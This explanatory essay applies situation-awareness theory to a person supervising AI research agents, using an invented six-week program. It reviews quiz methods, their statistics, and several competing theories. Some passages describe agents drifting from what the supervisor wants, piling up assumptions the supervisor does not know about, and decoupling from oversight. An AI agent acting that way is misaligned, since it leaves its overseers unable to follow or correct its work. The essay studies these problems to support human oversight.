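Projection is the level at which a research supervisor most needs testing, but the projection questions hardly worked. The average score was 0.40 and nobody got more than one point, so there was almost no variation to correlate with other measures.

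Salmon and colleagues concluded that freeze probes suit stable tasks in which researchers can say beforehand what a person should be aware of. For unpredictable real-world work, they had previously used interviews, which let people describe afterward what had mattered. Although their own interviews had just done badly, they thought interviews might still be needed for such work, and they suggested better questions.

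The invented program is an unpredictable case. Nobody could have written a question in week three about the order of the training examples, because nobody knew then that the order mattered.

### Quizzing a supervisor

A supervisor can pause the agents for a quiz but hardly needs to, because very little changes in ten minutes.

Repeating the program is much harder. Researchers can put 20 pilots through the same simulated flight, give half of them a new display, and attribute any clear difference to the display. If the invented program started again under a different supervisor, luck would produce different results and the agents would choose different experiments. The second supervisor would face a different situation, and questions about it could be easier or harder.

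The timing of the quiz also matters more for a supervisor than for a pilot. A pilot checks the instruments all the time, and so is about as well informed at one random freeze as at another. A supervisor is best informed just after a review and worst informed just before the next one, when even a perfect memory of the last report may be out of date.

A tester could mark every answer twice, once against the last report and once against the program's current state. A supervisor who gets nine out of ten right against the report but five against the current state remembers the report well but reviews the program too rarely.

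Hiding the records is harder to justify. A pilot has no time to look up an altitude in an emergency, so blanking the screens tests something the job requires, but a supervisor who forgets how many runs failed can open the log. A closed-book quiz would favor someone who happens to remember numbers over someone who keeps excellent notes. Pilots could still describe the situation after five or six minutes, but that doesn't justify hiding a supervisor's notes, because the supervisor doesn't need to manage without them.

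But a supervisor does need to remember some facts to notice when a new result contradicts them. The tester could hide the records for a few questions about these facts, such as which data the main result depends on, and let the supervisor consult the records for the rest.

Questions can also change what people know. In 1995 Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that freeze questions may remind people of things they had stopped thinking about. Endsley's original studies found that stopping the simulation didn't change how people behaved during it. But those people went straight back to work, whereas a supervisor who can't say in week one how many runs failed has a week to start counting them. By week three the supervisor may be using the quiz as a checklist. This is good for the program, but the quiz no longer measures what the supervisor would have known without it.

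SPAM avoids the memory problem because the records stay open. But it mainly measures how quickly people answer, and a difference of a few seconds means little in a job where people can take all afternoon. With an AI assistant that searches the logs, a supervisor or even someone unfamiliar with the program could answer most factual questions almost at once.

Self-ratings are the easiest to use at any pace, and nothing about a slower pace makes them more accurate.

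### When nobody knows the answer yet

A freeze question should have an answer that researchers can easily mark right or wrong, according to the summary of Endsley's rules in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*. This is simple in a flight simulator, because the computer has recorded every altitude.

Perception is also fairly simple to measure in a research program. The answer to "How many variants of method C failed in week three?" is 30, and it is in the logs if the agents kept them properly.

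The correct answer to a comprehension question such as "Does method C work?" changes during the program. In week three, a tester who relied on the agents' report would mark "yes" as correct. After the discovery in week four about the order of the training examples, "yes" becomes wrong and "no" becomes right, even if the person who said "no" was acting on a hunch. Both people's scores change, although what they understood in week three has not.

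It would be fairer to ask what the evidence supported at the time. The best answer in week three was something like "one success in 31 attempts, and nobody has repeated it". To grade that answer, the tester needs an expert who knows the evidence. An expert on a nuclear plant can judge an operator's answer from general knowledge of the plant, but an expert on the invented program would have to study 280 new results a week, and only the supervisor's job includes that.

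Projection questions can often be answered later. If the supervisor predicts that method C will succeed on a second run, the agents can test that within hours. But if the agents drop method B after one run, nobody will find out whether it would have worked on a larger dataset, so the supervisor gets no credit for good judgment about abandoned ideas. The supervisor's own decisions also affect the outcome. The designers of the Process Overview Measure could rerun a scenario without such decisions, but rerunning a research program would take six weeks, and the outcome might differ for other reasons.

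Forecasting researchers handle delayed answers by asking for probabilities and scoring them once the result is known. A common method is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A supervisor who gives method C an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it succeeds (0.2²) and 0.64 if it fails (0.8²). Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. We can learn very little from a single forecast, because sensible 80% forecasts should still be wrong one time in five.

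The supervisor could also use computing power to get answers. If every weekly quiz included ten questions about whether a result would hold up, the agents could repeat those ten experiments in six hours. Over six weeks that would be 60 experiments, just under 4% of the program, which would probably benefit from the repeats.

### What people have tried

*Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes the closest thing to a slow freeze probe, which was used in a military training exercise. Twice a day, at fixed times, a questionnaire about the current situation appeared on each staff member's screen, and the exercise resumed after they filled it in. So people can take regular quizzes during longer work. But the researchers needed to know the events in advance to write the questions, which is mostly impossible in research.

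Another option is to let people consult the records under a time limit, for example ten questions with two minutes for each. The AgentGUI experiment similarly timed people looking up facts about an agent's run, but its purpose was to test the display, and the people weren't responsible for the work.

| Adaptation | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|
| Regular pop-up quizzes | A military training exercise |
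| Open records with a time limit | Looking up facts in agents' logs; SPAM is similar but has no fixed limit |
| Asking for confidence with each answer | A few studies of situation awareness |
| Scoring probabilities once results arrive | Forecasting studies, but not as a test of awareness |
| Replaying old records to many people | Weather forecasters working through past storms |
| Repeating experiments to mark a quiz | Apparently nowhere |

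None of these seems to have been a test of someone supervising a research program over several weeks.

Open records work best with questions that require judgment, such as "Which of this week's results would you repeat first, and why?" An assistant could suggest an answer but can't settle the question by searching the logs. These questions are also the hardest to mark.

### Sixty answers

Even a perfect quiz would produce very little data. Suppose the supervisor of the invented program answers ten questions at each of the six reviews and gets 42 of the 60 right, or 70%. If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is

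1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points either way. The supervisor's real level could be anywhere from 58%, which is rather poor, to 82%, which is quite good.

Answers from the same session probably aren't independent. A supervisor who doesn't know about the 30 failed variants might get four questions wrong for that reason alone. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*, where *k* is the number of questions in a session and *r* is how strongly answers in the same session are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all correct or all wrong).

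| *r* | 60 answers are worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | ±12 points |
| 0.1 | 32 | ±16 points |
| 0.2 | 21 | ±19 points |
| 0.5 | 11 | ±27 points |

Nobody knows what *r* would be for a research supervisor. These margins are also too narrow, because six sessions are too few to estimate how much sessions vary. A standard correction raises the margin for an *r* of 0.2 from 19 points to about 25.

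Researchers easily overlook this problem. Ten of the 38 papers that Bakdash and colleagues analyzed had treated repeated measurements as if they were independent.

The SAGAT procedure requires scoring the three levels separately, which leaves 20 answers per level. The margin of error is then 20 points, even if every answer is independent. If a supervisor scored 80% on perception and 60% on projection, that would not be good evidence of a real difference between the two.

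Longer quizzes would barely help. With 30 questions per session and an *r* of 0.2, the margin falls only from 19 points to 17, because the extra questions mostly reveal the same misunderstandings. More frequent sessions would help more. Two questions a day for 42 days would give 84 answers and reduce the margin to 11 points. But that figure treats each day's session as independent, even though a supervisor who reviews the program weekly learns nothing new between reviews.

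A comparison needs far more data than this. Suppose a new dashboard raises the share of correct answers from 70% to 80%, a substantial improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 290 independent answers with each dashboard, which would take five six-week programs per dashboard. If *r* is 0.2, they would need 14 programs per dashboard, or 28 in all. Differences between supervisors and between programs would raise the number further.

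Few organizations will run 28 similar programs to test a dashboard. Researchers could instead record one program and have 28 people work through its six weekly reports in a day or two, with half using each dashboard. Everyone would get the same questions, and the researchers could check some of the answers against how the program turned out. However, the participants would not have a week to forget each report, and their decisions would not affect what the agents did next.

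## Would another theory of understanding fit research better?

A quiz records what a supervisor knows at one moment, and Endsley's theory is mainly about that knowledge. Some of her critics think the way people form and abandon an understanding matters more. Others think one person's knowledge is the wrong thing to study, or that the theory depends on a mistaken idea of what knowing is. Endsley replied to all of them in 2015, mostly with flying and similar work in mind, and some of her replies are less convincing when applied to research.

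### A state or a process

*Sensemaking* is the process of building, testing and revising an explanation of events. In 2006 Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman distinguished it from situation awareness, which they described as the state of knowledge a person reaches. In the invented program, the supervisor's belief in week three that method C works is part of their situation awareness, while sensemaking includes how they came to believe it and what would change their mind.

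Endsley also separates the state of situation awareness from the processes that people use to maintain it, and she treats sensemaking as the slow, effortful subset of those processes. She argues that skilled people usually understand a situation at once because they recognize a familiar pattern. They deliberate only in exceptional cases, in her view, because work such as flying usually moves too fast. She adds that sensemaking is a search for the reasons behind past events, while situation awareness is forward-looking.

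This is a good reply about pilots, but it depends on their having to act quickly. A supervisor with a free afternoon can deliberate, and new findings are the least likely to match a familiar pattern. With 280 results and under two minutes for each, the supervisor can't think hard about all of them, but can think hard about the three or four that could change the program's direction. So deliberation may be a large part of supervising research, even if it is rare in a cockpit.

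The contrast between explaining past results and predicting future ones is also weak in science. If researchers learn that method C succeeded only because of the order of the training examples, they can explain the past result and predict that the method will fail when the examples are in a different order.

### Data and frames

In *FOCUS*, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) developed a detailed account of sensemaking, the data/frame model, for the US Army. A *frame* is a story, map or other structure that a person uses to explain the data. It also affects which facts the person notices. People usually build their first frame around one or two striking facts, and a bad first frame can be hard to undo.

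In 2002, for example, American officers in Afghanistan learned that a provincial governor had met with US adversaries. Most of the officers concluded that he opposed the United States, and a report of a second meeting strengthened that view. But the governor was trying to improve relations with other groups in his area, and the meetings were part of his job.

The model has six activities, in no fixed order. Sieck and colleagues drew partly on 14 accounts their coworkers gave of getting lost while driving, so an invented driver makes a suitable example.

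| Activity | A driver on the way to a lake |
|---|---|
| Elaborate the frame | Passes a gas station and adds it to a mental map of the lake road |
| Question the frame | Notices that a bridge should have appeared by now |
| Preserve the frame | Decides that the bridge must be farther on |
| Compare frames | Wonders whether this is the lake road or the mill road |
| Reframe | Decides it is the mill road, and sees why the sun was on the wrong side |
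| Seek a frame | Has no idea which road this is, and looks for any landmark |

Sensemaking usually starts when something contradicts a person's expectations. Sieck and colleagues also think that nobody has a complete mental model of a complex, open system. Even most experts rely on fragments, such as rules of thumb and links between one cause and one effect. This describes researchers rather well, since they study something they don't yet understand.

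In one experiment, people read about a real problem in Kosovo, where Serb students took a bus to college under US military escort. As the army reduced the escort, ridership fell from 60 to 80 students a day to 10, because the students' mothers had stopped them from going. About 73% of the readers recognized the drop as the main problem, but few asked why the students had stopped riding. Five of the 17 people with field experience asked, compared with three of the other 43. These counts are calculated from the proportions that Sieck and colleagues reported. Only three people thought of the students' families, and those with field experience were no more likely to do so.

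Most people noticed the important fact but didn't question it. Those with more experience asked better questions but didn't give better answers, though nobody in the experiment could ask a student.

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar had found something similar in science. In a 1993 study, he asked people to use a simulated laboratory to discover how genes control other genes. They started from the same wrong hypothesis as the biologists who first solved the problem. Those who set out to explain the results that didn't fit tended to find the answer, while those who kept looking for support for the hypothesis never did. In real biology laboratories, Dunbar saw that experienced scientists were more willing to abandon a hypothesis. But the most experienced sometimes threw out good data that confirmed theirs, so a supervisor can also question too much.

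The data/frame model doesn't settle how readily people should preserve a frame. A supervisor who blames a bug for a contrary result is preserving one, which is correct only if there is a bug. Almost anything a person does will fit one of the six activities, so it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the model. Sieck and colleagues themselves say the activities need a more precise description. The three levels of situation awareness have a similar weakness when people use them only to label mistakes.

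### Can a program know something that nobody knows?

*Distributed situation awareness* treats awareness as a property of a whole system of people and devices. In *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, Stanton, Salmon and Walker describe this awareness as arising from interactions among those people and devices. Each person has a different view of the situation, suited to their own job, and these views have to be compatible but not identical. People and devices keep the system going through *transactions*, in which one passes on information that another uses for a different purpose. For example, a controller's instruction means something different to the pilot who is flying than to the pilot who is monitoring.

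Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. The crew didn't understand why it had disconnected or what to do next. Someone studying only the pilots' minds would start with that confusion, while Stanton and colleagues would start with the instruments and what they did and didn't convey to the crew.

This approach suits a program of 1,680 experiments, which is more than one person can follow. Scientists have long worked this way. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single member does.

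Endsley rejected the idea that devices share in awareness: "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness' of the situation or of anything else." She also objected that if awareness belongs to the system, the system seems to count as aware whenever the necessary information is somewhere in it. In week three of the invented program, the 30 failed variants of method C were in the logs. It would be absurd to call the program aware of these failures when the supervisor was about to let the agents build on method C for another week.

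The objection isn't entirely fair, because Stanton's 2006 definition refers to "activated knowledge for a specific task", and a log that nobody opens doesn't meet that condition. On the distributed view, the program lacked awareness in week three because the information never got from the logs into the report, which is a failed transaction.

The case is harder when all the transactions among the agents succeed. Suppose one agent records that every run used the same order of examples, another works out that method C depends on that order, and a third stops building on method C. These decisions are all sound, but the supervisor doesn't understand any of them. A follower of Stanton could reasonably call this system aware, because each agent had the knowledge it needed.

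Endsley's reply is weaker for an agent that chooses its own experiments than it was for displays and radar. She allowed that an artifact could have situation awareness if it were "itself a cognizant and independent decision maker". Such an agent is a fairly independent decision maker, though people disagree about whether it is cognizant of anything.

Whether the program needs a person who understands it depends on its purpose. If the only goal is a faster training recipe, the agents might deliver one without anybody knowing why it works. But if a person has to decide whether to release the model, or wants to learn something from the research, that person is part of the system and needs some of the knowledge. Without it, awareness would be incomplete by the distributed theory's own standard. This supervisor is also worse off than Hardwig's physicists, because each part of their experiment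 had somebody on the team who could explain it, whereas the only explanation of an automated experiment may be a log from an agent that has stopped running.

Stanton and colleagues accept that other theories sometimes fit better than their own. They recommend theories of individual awareness for stable tasks with an accepted right way to do them, such as a pilot's checks before takeoff, and theories of whole systems for changing situations without such a standard. A supervisor does both kinds of work. Checking whether the report covers all 280 experiments is much like going through a checklist, but there is no accepted right way to decide what a failed experiment means.

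They also cite growing evidence that distributed awareness is associated with success at a task. Stanton or his regular coauthors co-wrote most of the studies, so independent tests would help, as they would for Endsley's measures. Salmon and Plant, in *Distributed situation awareness*, have since extended the approach to AI and whole societies, but this doesn't make it better tested.

### A correct picture of what?

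Roel van Winsen and Sidney Dekker raised a more basic objection in 2015, arguing that Endsley treats awareness as a mirror of the outside world. On that view, it makes sense to score a person's picture of the world for accuracy and completeness. They traced this separation of mind from world to the 17th century, and thought it left out how people think with their tools and surroundings.

In *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015), John Flach described a choice between two views. In the *dyadic* view, mind and matter are two systems, and researchers concentrate on structures in the mind. In the *triadic* view, mind and world form a single system, and the mind is a means of adapting to what a situation demands.

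Endsley replied that her theory covers more than what happens in people's heads, because it includes a loop in which they gather information and act on their environment. Wickens agreed with her that the critics had committed fallacies. Van Winsen and Dekker found the loop unconvincing because her diagram reduces the whole environment to one box with an arrow coming out of it.

This dispute makes little practical difference to an air traffic controller, because the distance between two aircraft doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and radar records it. The objection is more serious for research, partly because nobody has the right answer yet.

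The state of an inquiry includes people's judgments and plans. The agents dropped method B after one run on a small dataset. It could be a failure, an open question or a low priority, depending partly on what the supervisor and the agents plan to do about it. A supervisor who calls an idea promising also changes the situation, because the agents then spend a week on it. In both cases the supervisor helps create the situation that, under the theory, the supervisor's understanding should mirror.

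But the critics can take this too far. There may be no single correct picture of an inquiry to judge a supervisor against, but a supervisor can still get many facts about it wrong. The 30 variants failed whether or not the supervisor knew. Whether method C helps in a new order of examples depends on the model and the data, not on anyone's interpretation. Without facts like these, we couldn't say that the supervisor was wrong about anything in week three.

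Dekker also worries about how people use the concept. In 2006 the ferry Queen of the North hit an island off British Columbia and sank, and two passengers died. A court convicted Karl Lilgert, one of the ship's officers, in 2013. According to van Winsen and Dekker, the prosecution had successfully argued that he failed in his duty to maintain situation awareness.

*Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), a reply to Dekker, uses the distributed theory to argue that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. That view would protect the invented program's supervisor from blame for failures that the agents left out of their report. It could also become an excuse if everyone in an organization decided that noticing such gaps was the system's job.

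### When the agents keep changing

*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps Endsley's three levels for work with AI agents but changes what people have to be aware of. It starts from a team version of the theory, in which members coordinate by perceiving, understanding and expecting roughly the same things.

They argue that AI agents are harder to follow than earlier software because more about them is open-ended. An agent decides what to do as it goes, so nobody can specify its course of action in advance. Its explanations can be fluent with little evidence behind them. The agent itself may also change between sessions, because a developer updates the model or someone changes its instructions, tools or memory. This could easily happen during a six-week program. If the model changed on day 20, a difference between the results of week two and week four might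 come from the agents rather than the methods they were testing.

Lou and colleagues therefore redefine each level, for the agent as well as the person.

| Level | What the person needs | What researchers would look for in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Noticing when the work takes a real turn, or when an early step limits later ones | Which facts and instructions it takes in, and how much weight it gives them |
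| Comprehension | Judging whether the way the agent has divided up the problem still serves the goal | How it represents the task, and what it infers that the person wants |
| Projection | Anticipating where the work is going, how the agent will trade one goal against another, and whether its objectives will stay the same | What it expects to happen next, including how the person will react |

Suppose that on day 3 the agents decide to test everything on a very small model. This decision limits what all the later results can show, though it looks like a minor convenience. A supervisor would need to notice that it matters more than the day's best score.

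The agent's side of the table is hard to fill in. Lou and colleagues suggest using summaries of what the agent attended to, and tools that translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand. They acknowledge that many current systems reveal little of this.

Lou and colleagues' main new idea is projection congruence, the degree to which a person and an AI system expect the same future and weigh competing goals the same way. The two can agree on every fact about the program and still differ in their expectations or priorities. Lou and colleagues recommend comparing whole ranges of expected futures rather than single predictions, and leave the choice of measure to later research.

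One simple measure would add up the overlap between two forecasts. These numbers are invented.

| Next week's work | Supervisor's forecast | Agents' forecast | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with method C | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Return to method A | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Combine the two | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The same calculation works for goals. If the supervisor gives equal weight to speed and reliability, and the agents put 90% of the weight on speed, the overlap is again 60%.

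Two forecasts can be highly congruent and both be wrong. In week three, the supervisor and the agents could all have wrongly agreed that method C would keep winning. Projection congruence indicates only how likely the agents are to surprise the supervisor. Some disagreement may be useful in research, because it shows which experiment to run next.

### Can more updates make things worse?

Theories of teamwork usually assume that people who keep updating each other will come to understand a situation more similarly. Lou and colleagues argue that when people work with AI agents, repeated updates may instead make their understandings diverge. The agents may revise their plans faster than a person can follow. Each step can look reasonable even as the work drifts from what the person wanted. A person's feedback also depends on what the agents have already told them, so their approval may only reflect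 the agents' own assumptions. And a correction can stop being useful when the agents' priorities change, which Lou and colleagues call *corrective obsolescence*.

Some arithmetic helps separate two versions of this claim. Suppose the agents rely on ten assumptions that the supervisor doesn't know about, and that the number grows by half each week as the agents build on them. The last column depends on what happens at the weekly review.

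| Effect of each review | Weekly change | Unknown assumptions after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals 40% of them | × 0.9 | 5 |
| Reveals 20% of them | × 1.2 | 30 |
| Reveals none | × 1.5 | 114 |
| Reveals none, and the supervisor's approval makes the agents build on them faster | × 1.7 | 241 |

A review that reveals 20% of the assumptions is much better than no review, but it doesn't keep up with the agents. Each review would have to reveal at least a third to stop the number of unrevealed assumptions from growing. The review itself does harm only in the last row. Lou and colleagues discuss these problems together, but each needs a different remedy. A supervisor who is falling behind should review more thoroughly, while one whose approval does harm should withhold it until they have checked something that didn't come from the agents' own account.

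Lou and colleagues also describe *oversight decoupling*, in which a person and an agent agree about the state of the work, but the person has lost track of how the agent makes its decisions. They suggest preventing this by requiring human approval at set points, such as before an agent exceeds the original scope of its task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to other systems.

Their paper is conceptual and lists questions for researchers, but they tested none of this. Some of the evidence they cite comes from studies of people taking advice from algorithms, in which early advice tended to anchor later judgments. Those studies are very different from six weeks of research. The paper also considers only one person working with one agent, not a supervisor with many. Kirgis and colleagues provide a little support for the paper's doubts about updating, since the agents in their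 study went through many rounds of AI review and mostly added caveats without fixing the main flaw.

### A surprise in week four

These theories can be compatible. *Situation awareness systems, states and processes* argues that descriptions of awareness as a state, a process and a system depend on one another. But each theory would lead a supervisor to do something different first.

For example, the agents discover in week four that method C's advantage disappears when the training examples are in a new order. The supervisor reads about it at the next review.

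| Approach | The supervisor's question | A sensible first step |
|---|---|---|
| Endsley's three levels | What has changed in what I know, understand and expect? | List the results and plans that depend on the old order |
| Sensemaking | What would explain both the old results and this one? | Run experiments that could separate the explanations |
| Distributed awareness | Where was the information about the order, and why did it go no further? | Have agents pass on the settings along with each result |
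| Dekker and Flach | Why was it reasonable to believe in method C? | Look at what the reports showed and how much time there was to read them |
| Lou and colleagues | Do the agents expect and want the same things as I do? | Compare plans, and require approval for further work on method C |

Sensemaking gives the supervisor the most useful next step, which is to compare at least three explanations. The new run may contain a bug, method C may depend on something about the old order, or its original success may have been luck. The agents could run both method C and the baseline once in each of ten new orders, and five more times in the old order with fresh random numbers. These 30 experiments would take 18 hours.

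| Explanation | Old order | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| The new run had a bug | Method C usually wins | Method C usually wins |
| Method C depends on the old order | Method C usually wins | No consistent advantage |
| The original success was luck | No consistent advantage | No consistent advantage |

The supervisor should work through this personally rather than just read an agent's conclusion. Sieck and colleagues warned that software can condense data for an analyst but can't directly transmit understanding, because people interpret whatever they receive through their own frames.

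Endsley's theory doesn't help much in choosing among the three explanations, but it is more useful for working out how far the problem extends. All 840 results from the first three weeks used the old order, and the plans for weeks five and six may rely on some of them. The distributed theory could help prevent the problem from happening again, but it would mean a longer report for someone who already has too much to read.

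Lou and colleagues point to a disagreement that the 30 experiments would miss. The supervisor and the agents could agree on all 30 results and still disagree about what to do next. Suppose the tests show that method C works well, but only in the old order. Agents that mainly aim for speed may make that order permanent and carry on. That is sensible if everyone who uses the recipe can use the same order, but it doesn't help a supervisor who wanted a method that works elsewhere.

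All of this starts with a surprise, and through week three nothing about the order of the examples had surprised anyone. The supervisor could have asked earlier what else might explain method C's success, but none of these theories would have led them to suspect the order, and they discovered its effect because an agent happened to change it.
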